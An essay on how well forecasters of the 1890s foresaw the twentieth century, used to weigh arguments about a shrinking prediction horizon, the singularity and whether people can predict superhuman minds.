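Two British writers, the chemist William Crookes and the novelist H. G. Wells, each worked alone. Crookes wrote an article on electricity for the *Fortnightly Review* of February 1892 and set no date for most of what he expected. Wells tried to be more systematic. His book *Anticipations* (Wells 1902), first published in 1901, was an attempt to work out how transport, cities, war and government would develop during the twentieth century. He complained that there were very few serious forecasts, although a bibliographer had told him of more than a hundred fictional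 books and pamphlets about the future.

Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* (1888) was the most influential of those fictions in America. Its hero falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find the United States a socialist utopia (World's Fair Chicago 1893, *Edward Bellamy Looks Backward to the 1893 World's Fair*, 2024). The French illustrator Albert Robida's comic novel *La Vie électrique*, published in the early 1890s, is set in 1955. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction*, very few science-fiction writers have claimed to predict anything. Bellamy was arguing for a political programme and Robida was largely joking, so their books are better evidence of what people could imagine than of what they expected.

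### Electricity, radio and television

Forecasters did well with electricity. John Wanamaker, who ran the US Post Office, expected telephones to come within everyone's reach. Charles Foster, the Treasury Secretary, thought cheap current would bring household conveniences, lifts and all sorts of machinery. Watkins listed electric stoves, dishwashers and coffee grinders, though he put them in central kitchens that would send cooked meals to homes by pneumatic tube or motor wagon. He also predicted something close to air conditioning, with homes getting hot and cold air on tap from a central plant.

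Television was a common idea. Among the 74 Americans, the critic Octavus Cohen described a "telephote" that would let a reasonably well-off man see and hear a city's entertainments at home. Robida's characters talk face to face through a "téléphonoscope". Watkins predicted that cameras connected electrically to screens thousands of miles away would show American theatre audiences coronations and battles on other continents, with sound. Once people had the telephone, adding pictures was an obvious wish, and George du Maurier had already drawn such a machine for *Punch* in 1878. Bellamy's citizens of 2000 hear live concerts at home by telephone, and by 1890 a company in Paris was already selling opera to subscribers this way.

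Bellamy's citizens also use "credit cards", which resemble modern ones mostly in name, though readers often count them as a correct prediction. Each card gives its holder an equal share of the nation's yearly product, in a country that has abolished money.

Crookes made the most impressive forecast of a device. Heinrich Hertz had produced radio waves in a laboratory only a few years earlier. Crookes, in *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, saw that waves a yard or more long would pass through walls and London fog, and proposed using them to send telegraph messages without wires. His full text, which Tesla Universe's *Some Possibilities of Electricity* reproduces, lists what was still missing:

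- a simpler and more reliable way to generate waves of a chosen length;
- a more sensitive receiver that would respond to some wavelengths and ignore others;
- a way to send the waves in a chosen direction.

He had seen messages sent from one part of a house to another by nearly the same means. Guglielmo Marconi was sending signals over miles before the decade ended.

Crookes pictured two friends exchanging Morse code on an agreed wavelength. He noticed that anyone within range could listen in, considered this a defect, and suggested fixing it with narrow beams, secret wavelengths or codes. He described the equipment correctly, including the tuning screw, but did not foresee that most people would use it to listen to broadcasts, which rely on anyone within range being able to hear them.

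### Trains, cars and aircraft

Most of the 1893 contributors assumed that people would travel by train in the future, but they disagreed about how fast. Foster expected electric trains to run at 100 miles an hour and get from New York to Chicago in seven or eight hours. Westinghouse, who had made his fortune from railway brakes, thought this both dangerous and unprofitable. His argument appears in Paul Craig's review of *Today Then* (American Physical Society, 1995). Even a perfect brake could slow a train by only about 3 miles an hour each second, so a train travelling at 90 miles an hour would need 30 seconds and nearly 2,000 feet to stop. After the first 1,000 feet it would still be going faster than 60. Westinghouse expected trains to run steadily at 40 miles an hour, at which speed the trip would take a little over 20 hours.

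He was nearly right about the train, which still takes around 20 hours. But by 1990 most people in a hurry flew, which took two or three hours, and he could not have predicted that from his calculation.

Some of the 74 predicted air travel, most confidently John Ingalls, a former senator from Kansas. He wrote that long before 1993 people would travel from New York to London between sunrise and sunset, and that a citizen would call for his dirigible as he then called for his buggy. The first prediction came true, though with airplanes rather than dirigibles. William Peffer, then a serving senator from Kansas, also expected people to "navigate the air", and he predicted a five-hour working day and the abolition of war.

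The more careful forecasters did worse. Watkins wrote that airships would exist but would not compete with land and sea transport for passengers or freight. He expected travellers to reach England in two days on electric ships that skimmed the waves on a film of air. Wells believed people would learn to fly but put the subject in a footnote because he thought flight very unlikely to change transport much. He explained that man is a land animal and easily made giddy. Both men expected aircraft to matter in war.

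None of the 74 mentioned the petrol car, which Karl Benz had patented seven years earlier. Foster's "electrical carriages" came closest. In 1896, a Chicago newspaper held a competition for stories set in 2000, and two of the three prize-winners imagined powered road vehicles. One of the two was L. Frank Baum, who later wrote *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. By 1900 Watkins was predicting that motor vehicles would replace horses for every purpose, including hearses and street sweeping. He also wrongly thought they would cost less than a horse. Mental Floss' *Fact Check* puts the price of a horse in 1895 at about $60, or some $1,170 in 2000 dollars, while the average new car in 2000 cost more than $20,000.

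Wells expected motor lorries, long-distance coaches and private cars that could travel 300 miles in a day. He thought these vehicles would need their own roads, surfaced with very good asphalt or, more probably, some quite new material. The roads he described resemble modern motorways, with the two directions of traffic kept apart and bridges in place of crossings.

Wells predicted the growth of suburbs by assuming that people will spend at most an hour commuting each way. A city whose people walk can then extend about four miles from its centre, and one whose people use horses can extend seven or eight. At 30 miles an hour the limit is 30 miles, which encloses more than 2,800 square miles, because the area grows with the square of the speed. Wells concluded that great cities would spread out until Londoners could live almost anywhere in southern England. He admitted that he had once expected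 London to grow sevenfold again, as it had over the previous century, and to house its people in gigantic tenements. He gave up that forecast when he asked what had made cities grow.

He still made large errors with this method. He thought it fairly safe to predict that Berlin and St Petersburg would each pass twenty million people, but in 1990 Berlin had about three and a half million and St Petersburg about five million.

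### Medicine and war

Contributors to the 1893 collection knew what they wanted from medicine but not how doctors would provide it. The Brooklyn preacher T. DeWitt Talmage expected cancer and consumption (tuberculosis) to become as easy to cure as influenza. He was right about most tuberculosis but too hopeful about cancer. None of the contributors imagined antibiotics, organ transplants or bypass surgery. They also didn't foresee that medical progress would make deaths from illness rare among young children in rich countries, an omission American Heritage calls surprising.

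Talmage overestimated how long people would live, and Watkins underestimated it. Talmage thought 150 would not be an unusual age, according to Mental Floss' *21 Predictions for 1993 from 1893*. Watkins expected Americans to live 50 years instead of 35, but life expectancy at birth was already about 47 in 1900, and by 2000 it was 77. Playing in the World Game's *Predictions from 1900*, which reproduces most of his list, points out that both his starting figure and his forecast were too low.

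Watkins did better with medical imaging. He wrote that doctors would see and photograph a living heart using "rays of invisible light". By 1900 forecasters could draw on X-rays, which nobody had foreseen in 1890. But he also predicted that doctors would replace most pills by using an electric current to drive drugs through the skin to the lungs.

Nuclear weapons have a similar history. The Great Ideas (2022) notes that Wells put atomic bombs, thrown by hand from an open aeroplane, into a 1914 novel, and that writers had already been discussing atomic weapons for years. In 1890 nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so forecasters had no known science from which to extrapolate to such weapons.

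None of the 1893 contributors anticipated anything like the First World War, which began 21 years later, and Erastus Wiman expected a world without standing armies. Watkins foresaw the weapons more clearly: fleets of aircraft bombing cities from behind smoke, armoured "forts on wheels", aerial photography, and submarines able to destroy a navy.

He predicted submarines much better than Wells, who could not imagine one doing anything except suffocating its crew and sinking. Wells also thought that raiders attacking merchant ships would not last long, but in 1917 German submarines were sinking enough of them to threaten Britain's food supply. Wells had described a deadlock between two well-armed defensive lines, much like the trenches of 1914, but decided that real wars would be too one-sided to produce one.

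### Work, families and politics

Powderly predicted that the population of the United States would grow from 63 million to 300 million by 1992; it reached about 255 million. He expected the government to own the railways and telephones, trade unions to disappear because nobody needed them, and nobody to be very rich or very poor. He also thought criminals would take up little of anyone's time, but American prisons and jails held more than a million people in 1992.

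But he also predicted that parents would limit their families to the number of children they could support and educate. American women had about four children each in the 1890s and about two in 1990. He mentioned no method of contraception. His reason was political, as he thought large families supplied the wealthy with cheap labour. Church newspapers attacked him for the forecast.

The poet Ella Wheeler Wilcox expected women to become financially independent of men, and many did. She also expected servants to be more plentiful than ever and to train at government colleges. She didn't foresee that the change in women's lives would leave the rich with fewer servants. Robida had his heroine study engineering as part of the comedy. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, Wells, though otherwise thorough, seems never to have considered that almost as many women as men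 might take jobs.

Political forecasts went wrong in stranger ways. Chauncey Depew, a politician and railway lawyer, predicted that one American party would favour active national government and the other would leave as much as possible to private enterprise. He was right about the division, but he expected the Republicans to be the party of big government. A journalist whom Gizmodo quotes called laws against alcohol a "temporary aberration". That was true by 1993, but national Prohibition had been introduced and repealed in the meantime.

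The gloomier contributors' predictions have proved more accurate than the rest. Ingalls expected flight, worldwide telephones and cheap power, but thought none of it would improve politics or narrow the gap between rich and poor. The journalist Joseph Howard wrote that human nature would not change, so its results would not either. The Populist campaigner Mary Lease was much more typical. She expected three hours to count as a long day's work.

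### Eleven features of 1990

| Feature of 1990 | State in 1890 | Did anyone foresee the device? | Did anyone foresee the consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Benz had patented one in 1886 | Petrol cars not in 1893; Watkins and Wells foresaw mass motoring by 1901 | Wells foresaw motorways and suburbs |
| Airliners | Balloons flew; powered aeroplanes did not | Ingalls expected passenger airships | Ingalls foresaw same-day ocean crossings; Watkins and Wells rejected mass air travel |
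| Radio | Hertz had made the waves in a laboratory | Crookes, in 1892 | Private messages, but not broadcasting |
| Television | Telephones worked; Paul Nipkow had designed a scanning disc | Cohen, Robida and Watkins | Home entertainment and live events from abroad |
| Household electricity | A small minority of homes had electric light | Foster and Watkins | Appliances, but Wilcox still expected servants |
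| Antibiotics | Doctors knew that bacteria cause disease but could cure few infections | No | Talmage expected an easy cure for tuberculosis |
| Nuclear weapons | Nobody knew of radioactivity | No | Watkins expected giant guns to destroy whole cities |
| Computers | Punched-card machines tabulated the US census | No | No |
| The pill | Barrier contraceptives existed; nobody had isolated sex hormones | No | Powderly expected smaller families by choice |
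| Women's employment | About one American woman in five had paid work; by 1990 more than half did | Not a device | Wilcox foresaw financial independence; Wells missed the change |
| Life expectancy | Below 50 in the United States; by 1990 about 75 | Not a device | Watkins said 50 and Talmage 150 |

### Why some things were easier to foresee

Forecasters named five of the six devices in the table whose working principles were known in 1890, missing only the computer. They named none of the three that depended on undiscovered biology or physics. Nine cases are too few to give a rate, and choosing different rows would change the count, but the difference is easy to explain. Hertz had shown that radio waves existed, so Crookes could list the parts that radio still lacked, whereas nobody could make such a list for a nuclear weapon until the underlying physics was discovered.

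Crookes's article was right about wireless telegraphy, for which he could name the remaining steps, but wrong about another use of the same science, weather control. A few pages after discussing wireless telegraphy, he proposed that electrical engineers should make rain fall on fewer days and clouds gather only at night. He could not say what instruments this would need, and left the problem to the "inspirations" of the engineers.

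People did not always foresee a technology even when its working principle was known. Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, and Herman Hollerith's machines were tabulating the census of 1890, yet the 1893 contributors gave no hint of computers. Neither did the futuristic postcards of the period, according to a Wired article quoted by Mind Matters (2020). The electronics that made computers fast depended on later discoveries, but the petrol car already worked in 1893. The main change over the next eight years was that cars became a familiar sight.

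In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Expertise in the particular field made no difference, and general technical expertise helped only weakly, if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change.

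The table complicates Wise's finding a little. Forecasters sometimes foresaw an effect without the device that caused it, as Powderly did with small families and Talmage with tuberculosis. These effects were easy to predict because people already wanted them. The same was true of faster travel, cures and entertainment at home, even when the forecaster had the wrong machine in mind. Forecasters mostly missed the effects that nobody was asking for, such as the disappearance of servants or the world's dependence on oil. Craig remarks on how small a part oil played in the 1893 essays, although Americans had been drilling for it for 34 years.

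Wells's prediction of suburbs is the best counterexample, since few people in 1901 were asking for cities to spread across whole counties. He succeeded by reasoning from something that technology was unlikely to change, the time people spend commuting each day.

### How far to trust the scores

Wells has the highest score of any forecaster of the period. Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80 per cent of the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations* to be at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". Crabtree (2008), in *Discovering the Future*, repeats the result as a success rate of 60 to 80 per cent. That is well above the rate Wise found for Americans, and Wells probably was better than most. But Crabtree, who did the scoring alone, admired Wells, and "partly right" can be interpreted loosely. Only an anonymous amateur has scored Watkins's list, splitting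 it into 90 predictions and giving full credit to 45 and partial credit to 12.

Later judgments of these predictions can be too harsh or too generous. Wells expected the region around New York to reach 40 million people, and The Wilson Quarterly compares this with a metropolitan area of 19 million. But Wells meant a circle of about 31,000 square miles that included Philadelphia, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Mental Floss marks Watkins as plainly wrong for predicting that Americans would leave the city for the suburbs, because 79 per cent of them lived in urban areas by 2000. But the census counts most suburbs as urban, and about half the population lived in suburbs.

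The same article calls his forecast for trains "spot on" because Amtrak reports a top speed of 150 miles an hour. Watkins expected ordinary trains to run at 120 and express trains to get from New York to San Francisco in a day and a night, but that journey takes about three days. Playing in the World Game credits him with foreseeing the internet and digital photography because he predicted that newspapers would print telegraphed pictures of a battle within the hour. But Watkins wrote that people were already telegraphing photographs over short distances.

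The forecasts people remember are a selective sample even before anyone scores them. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) observes that people promptly forget most new-year forecasts, and singles out Watkins's as worth remembering. When his list circulated online again a few weeks later, one article was titled *Ten 100-year predictions that came true*. Far fewer people share his failed predictions, such as strawberries as big as apples or an alphabet without C, X or Q. Newspapers printed many other forecasts in December 1900, including one that people would talk with Martians, as ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century* (2000) recalls. Humorists do the opposite and collect only the blunders. A commenter on *Futurism's Track Record* recommends choosing past forecasts systematically to avoid both biases, but hardly anyone has done this for the 1890s.

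Omissions are also weaker evidence of poor foresight than they seem. None of the 74 writers mentioned the petrol car or the computer, but most wrote only a few hundred words on one or two subjects, for a fair that celebrated progress. A clergyman writing about disease did not leave out calculating machines because he had considered and rejected them. The omission of petrol is meaningful only for the handful who wrote about the future of road vehicles.

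## Does the surprise of the last century mean the next will be harder to foresee?

The forecasters of the 1890s missed enough of the following century to give defenders of the singularity thesis something to build on. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People in 1890 could not foresee the main features of life in 1990.
2. They failed because so much changed in that century. The number of years was not the problem, since people in 1090 could have foreseen 1190 fairly well.
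3. Change is speeding up, so the same amount of change now takes fewer years.
4. The prediction horizon is therefore shorter today than it was in 1890, and it will keep shrinking.

The claim about 1890 is too strong, because forecasters did describe television, same-day ocean crossings and suburbs. But the argument requires only that the century after 1890 was harder to foresee than earlier ones, which is very likely true of tools and daily work. This is less clear for politics. Someone in 1090 who expected life to go on as before would have been right about ploughs but wrong about the First Crusade, which Pope Urban II called five years later. The comparison is also uneven, because the forecaster in 1090 is imaginary and, unlike those of the 1890s, has no written predictions that could be proved wrong.

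### How fast the horizon would shrink

Suppose, for illustration, that the pace of change doubles every 50 years. If the pace in 1890 was 1 unit of change a year, it was 2 in 1940 and 4 in 1990, and the whole century brought about 216 units. Another 216 units would take only about 40 years from 1990, because the pace starts at 4 a year and keeps rising. From 2026, when the pace is about 6.6, they would take about 27 years. In general, when the pace is p times that of 1890, the same amount of change takes 50 × log₂(1 + 3/p) years, where 3 is the rise in the pace over the century, from 1 to 4.

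On these assumptions, picturing 2053 today is as hard as picturing 1990 was in 1890. Other doubling times give very different answers.

| Doubling time of the pace of change | Years to match 1890–1990, starting in 1990 | Years to match it, starting in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | 100 | 100 |
| 100 years | 58 | 47 |
| 50 years | 40 | 27 |
| 25 years | 24 | 11 |

Nobody has measured this doubling time. If change is not speeding up, the wait stays at a century. Steady doubling would shorten it but never bring it to zero. With a doubling time of 50 years, the wait would be about 12 years in 2090 and about 3 in 2190.

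The Independent's column about the journey from San Francisco to Atlanta argued that the horizon for prediction had already shrunk to a few years. Its travel forecast from 1700 correctly describes travel a century later, while those from 1800 and 1900 fail. But someone in the late 1990s who predicted that travellers in 2026 would drive to an airport and board a jet would have been right, as would someone in 1960, when jets were already crossing the country. Long-distance travel has become easier to foresee, so if the horizon is shrinking, it is not shrinking for everything.

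Another reason the column gave was that existing technologies can combine in more ways than anyone has time to examine. That was already true in 1890. A hundred technologies can form 4,950 pairs and about 10³⁰ combinations of any size. Forecasters have never relied on checking every combination, so their number does not explain why foresight would be getting worse.

The amount of change may also be a poor guide to how surprised people will be. Sandberg describes a model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence improves by the same amount every year. People barely notice the improvement while machines are far below them, then are astonished when machines pass quickly through the narrow range of human ability and go beyond it. The surprise is large even though nothing accelerates, so a century full of surprises is weak evidence that the underlying change was fast.

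### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine a far more abrupt acceleration, in which every discovery and invention from 1925 to 2025 arrives in the decade after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb in early 1927, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

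If technology had advanced ten times faster after 1925, the Moon landing would have been about four years away instead of 44. People in 1925 would have found it no harder to imagine, but they would have had less warning. Kennedy announced the goal about eight years before the landing, and from then on the public could see it coming. At ten times the speed, they would have had about ten months' notice. Good forecasters revise their views as evidence comes in, so losing that time would hurt their forecasts, though less than being unable to picture the future at all.

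MacAskill and Moorhouse add that technology would speed up but people would not. They compare this to living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions would suffer, but anything tied to the calendar or the human body would still change at its usual pace, which would keep part of the future predictable. In a decade with a century's worth of inventions, ten-year-olds would still turn twenty, and most existing houses would probably still be standing at the end.

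The two writers think such a decade is likely. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year once it matches the human total. They expect less of a speed-up in fields that depend on slow or costly experiments, such as drug development. If they are right, a century of change could fit into ten years much sooner than in the worked example above, where that happens only after 2100. But their forecast depends on how much AI will speed up research, and the surprises of the century after 1890 provide little evidence for that.

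### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason why nobody in 1890 could have foreseen 1990. He was attacking historicism, his term for the belief that scientific laws of history allow people to predict its next stages. His main example was Marxism. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument from the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history.

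The argument depends on the middle claim, which Popper defended by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone in 1890 who could explain how to build a transistor would already have had the knowledge, so the discovery would date from 1890. Popper admitted that this was not a formal proof and offered one in a later book. He argued there that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. A society cannot do so either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains.

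Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. Its author imagines a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. This is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's logic doesn't show that future people will know important things that nobody knows now. The author would bet that they will, because the past is full of discoveries that nobody expected. That is a good reason, but it comes from history, so discoveries such as X-rays and radioactivity support the argument more than logic does.

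Even if Popper's argument succeeds, it applies to only part of the future. Popper said that it allows social predictions of the form "if this happens, that will follow", and that it rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge shapes it. People can also know that a discovery is coming without knowing what it will be. The biologists who began the Human Genome Project in 1990 correctly expected to have the human DNA sequence within about fifteen years, though they could not have known the full sequence in advance. The forecasts of the 1890s fit this narrower reading, since they included none of the devices that depended on undiscovered science.

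The argument also applies equally to every century. If it proves that 1990 was unforeseeable from 1890, it proves the same about 1190 from 1090, which defenders of the singularity thesis deny. It therefore cannot explain why the period we can foresee should be getting shorter.

Popper also wrote that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Modern society is none of these things. A medieval village came much nearer to being stationary and repetitive, because each year's farming closely resembled the last. This better explains why a forecaster in 1090 would have had an easier task.

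Anyone who relies on Popper will have trouble also defending a predicted year for the singularity. In *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), Perone accuses futurists such as Kurzweil of treating exponential curves as laws of history, the habit Popper attacked.

### A horizon that always recedes

Every age has a limit to what it can foresee, and the limit moves forward as people approach it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2006 that a singularity would therefore always seem about to happen and never arrive. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he pointed out that an exponential curve on an ordinary chart seems to shoot straight up just before the right-hand edge. Extending the chart by a few decades makes that stretch look nearly flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. Someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded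 that the singularity was happening then. Kelly stood by the argument when he reposted the essay twenty years later.

Others had made similar objections in 1998. Michael Lorrey wrote to a mailing list that the singularity was only the horizon of what a person could foresee, and that people who grew more intelligent as they approached it would see further. Alexander Chislenko, in the collection *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on who is looking and keeps moving. He thought most people had already lost sight of the trends that mattered, so for them the singularity had arrived.

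In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed with Kelly that exponential growth is smooth, that it looks the same everywhere on the curve, and that the singularity is not a single event. But he argued that the same rate of growth can have very different effects at different points on the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 connected machines to 20,000, then 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later the network was doubling at the same rate, from 10 million machines towards 80 million, and it changed the lives of people who had never heard of the Arpanet.

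Kelly is right that no date on an exponential is special and that nothing singular need ever happen, but he has not shown that the horizon stays equally far away. In the worked example with a 50-year doubling time, someone in 1890 faces a century's worth of surprises by 1990, someone in 1990 faces as many by 2030, and someone in 2026 faces them by 2053, so the distance to the horizon falls from 100 years to 27. Similarly, a driver in thickening fog never reaches the edge of what they can see, but has less and less time to brake. The economist Robin Hanson also used the image of fog in the 1998 collection, but to make a calmer point. He saw no sharp horizon, only the usual gradual fading into many possibilities.

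Vinge answered that "horizon" sounded too much like the technological horizons of the past, which people had been flexible enough to cope with. He expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He accepted that a person who became more than human during the change would see only a horizon. The reply is coherent, but it depends entirely on superhuman intelligence, which played no part in the century after 1890.

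### Change has no agreed unit

The worked example measured change in units, but no such unit exists. Historians can count inventions, but they would also have to decide how much change each one represents, such as how much more penicillin should count than the tractor. Jones (2023) concedes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that economists have no great measure of ideas, since some are huge and others small.

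People have replaced one substitute for a proper measure with another. Chislenko recalled that they first plotted population, until its growth slowed, and then energy use, until that slowed too. They moved on to the expansion into space, and then to computer speed and memory. He thought people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, so all of history looks like preparation for that one thing.

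Computing power can be an especially misleading measure of change. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has access to 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive.

Income per person is a broader measure with a long record, and in the United States it grew steadily through the surprising century. *The Facts of Economic Growth*, an earlier survey by Jones, puts it at about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase at an average of about 2 per cent a year. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor all arrived without raising the growth rate. Jones suggests that a major new technology every few decades may have kept growth from slowing.

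Someone in 1890 who assumed growth of 2 per cent a year would have expected Americans in 1990 to be about seven times as rich, and would have been nearly right. Such a forecast was hardly possible in practice, because the government published no national income statistics until the 1930s, and economists worked out most of the earlier figures only later. Someone who forecast income correctly would also have known very little about daily life in 1990, since Americans could have spent the money on more horses and servants.

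These income figures can support either side of the argument. In percentage terms, growth has hardly changed since 1870, which gives no sign of a shrinking horizon. In dollars, annual growth has risen about 17-fold, from $60 (2 per cent of $3,000) to $1,000 (2 per cent of $50,000). If growth stays at 2 per cent, Americans will need about 31 years after 1990 to repeat the dollar gain of the previous century, but a hundred years to become seven times richer again. The comparison with 1890 doesn't show whether surprise depends on dollar gains or percentage gains, so anyone who infers a shrinking horizon from such figures has to explain why it should depend on dollars.

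Steady growth in the past doesn't guarantee steady growth in the future, either. Jones thinks AI may well raise the growth rate, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the rest, which he calls "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on his work to predict a modest effect in the medium term, even with AI capabilities growing very rapidly. If so, people could again see startling inventions alongside unremarkable growth, as they did after 1890.

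### Are forecasters any better now?

The argument for a shrinking horizon also depends on the assumption that people forecast no better than they did in 1890. Forecasters today can state probabilities, check them against results and learn which kinds of questions they forecast well. They also know physics that nobody knew in 1890, so they can rule out some future inventions with more confidence, such as one that sends messages faster than light.

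The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues have some evidence on forecasts over decades. In 1988 and 1997, specialists and generalists estimated the chances of political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long range subjective probability* (2023) reports that specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

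*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports the scores from the same research. They measure how often a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. On nuclear weapons, the specialists scored 0.98 over five years and 0.97 over 25, while the generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. Borders were harder to forecast, and even the five-year forecasts scored 0.86.

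The nuclear specialists forecast 25 years ahead almost as well as five. But the researchers had deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Most countries have never come close to building a bomb, so a forecaster could earn much of that score by rating Iran more likely to build one than Denmark. Forecasting inventions that depend on unknown science is a different task, and Wise found that expertise barely helped with technological forecasts made between 1890 and 1940.

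Nobody can yet say whether modern forecasting methods work better over a century. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* says the ideal test would be to collect many forecasts made by different methods and wait at least ten years for each result. It adds that, in the meantime, optimists list a few old forecasts that came true and pessimists list a few that failed.

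### What it would take to get a date or a wall

The forecasting failures of 1890 are good evidence that the next hundred years will bring large surprises, especially from discoveries nobody has made yet. They are also a reason to distrust any detailed picture of 2126, including one of a singularity. They do not indicate that the surprises will cluster in any particular decade.

To predict a date, a forecaster needs a measured trend and a threshold at which something important changes. Hyperbolic growth could produce a wall of the kind Vinge described, but steady doubling could not, because the forecasting horizon would always stay some distance ahead. A hyperbolic quantity that starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 200 years takes 100 years to gain its first unit, 33 to gain the second and 17 to gain the third. If each added unit brings as many surprises as the first, the horizon gets stuck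 just short of year 200.

Superhuman intelligence might make the future impossible to predict even without any such curve, if people could not work out what better minds would do. Bostrom warned in the 1998 collection that this is a very strong claim, since it means that people cannot learn anything useful about life after the singularity. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the singularity turn out well, because they could not know what difference their actions would make.

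## Can people predict what minds smarter than their own will do?

The comparison with 1890 doesn't show whether people can predict what smarter minds will do, because it involves no superhuman minds. Average IQ scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but a good engineer of 1890 could still have followed a patient explanation of the transistor. Vinge was worried about minds whose reasons people could not understand from any explanation. If he was right, people would be unable to predict the future even if technology changed slowly, which makes his version of the singularity thesis the strongest.

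Vinge did not set the argument out in steps in his 1993 essay, and he left its third premise unstated. Spelled out, it runs:

1. People will create minds far more capable than any human.
2. The choices of those minds will then shape the main features of life.
3. To foresee exactly what a mind will choose, a forecaster must be at least as capable as that mind.
4. No human forecaster will be.
5. Nobody can therefore foresee exactly how life will go once such minds exist.

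The third premise is Yudkowsky's point that predicting Deep Blue's every move would take equal skill at chess. It has exceptions, since a player with only one legal move is easy to predict, and a terrible player who owned a second Deep Blue could use it to predict the first. To predict a superhuman mind this way, though, a forecaster would need a second superhuman mind.

The premise also explains why novelists struggle to write characters smarter than themselves. A writer can call a character a genius, but showing it requires thinking of the brilliant plan. Writers can spend months working out what the character does in a second, or arrange the plot so that the plan succeeds. This can produce a character somewhat cleverer than the author, but probably not one as far above the author as people are above dogs. Vinge recalled that when he attempted a story about a human with amplified intelligence,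 the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

The argument is weakest at the word "exactly". Nobody can foresee exactly what a friend will say at dinner, but people predict their friends well enough to make plans with them. Getting from the fifth step to Vinge's "opaque wall" also requires showing that inexact forecasts would be useless.

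### The exchange of 1998

Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) is the fullest debate on this question. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' mailing list. Vinge noticed that his usual audiences doubted whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human. This group mostly accepted that such a machine was possible, but disputed his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

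Bostrom thought that superhuman AI and extremely fast technological development could both happen without the future becoming unpredictable, by which he meant that we could predict nothing except perhaps what follows directly from physics. To support this, he predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in a growing sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also thought that if several independent minds competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

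He called his boldest suggestion the track hypothesis. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and its technology will be powerful enough to make the world fit them. The world will therefore settle into whatever state ranks highest by those values. Each plausible set of values defines a "track" leading to its own outcome, so a forecaster needs only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears.

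Bostrom admitted that this might reveal little about daily life. Someone who knew that the new minds wanted as much pleasure as possible would still not know which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, or what it would feel like. A larger problem is that he assumed the creators would pass on their values unless they made a serious mistake. He imagined a superintelligence that turned the universe into park benches, and found it hard to see why anybody would build one. By 2014 he treated unintended values as a central danger. Goertzel (2015), reviewing *Superintelligence*, describes Bostrom as arguing that advanced AI could threaten human existence and might need to be restricted to a few government-approved researchers. If such mistakes are likely, the list of tracks has to include values that no human holds, which makes it too long to be a useful forecast.

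Hanson divided Vinge's case into two claims: that smarter minds produce still smarter ones faster, and that people could understand these minds no better than goldfish understand people. He objected to the first on economic grounds. Engineers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones get harder. Computers had made chip designers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law. Greater intelligence also makes some production cheaper, but a one-time fall in cost raises output once without necessarily raising its growth rate. If Hanson is right, people would have time to study each new kind of mind before the next one arrived.

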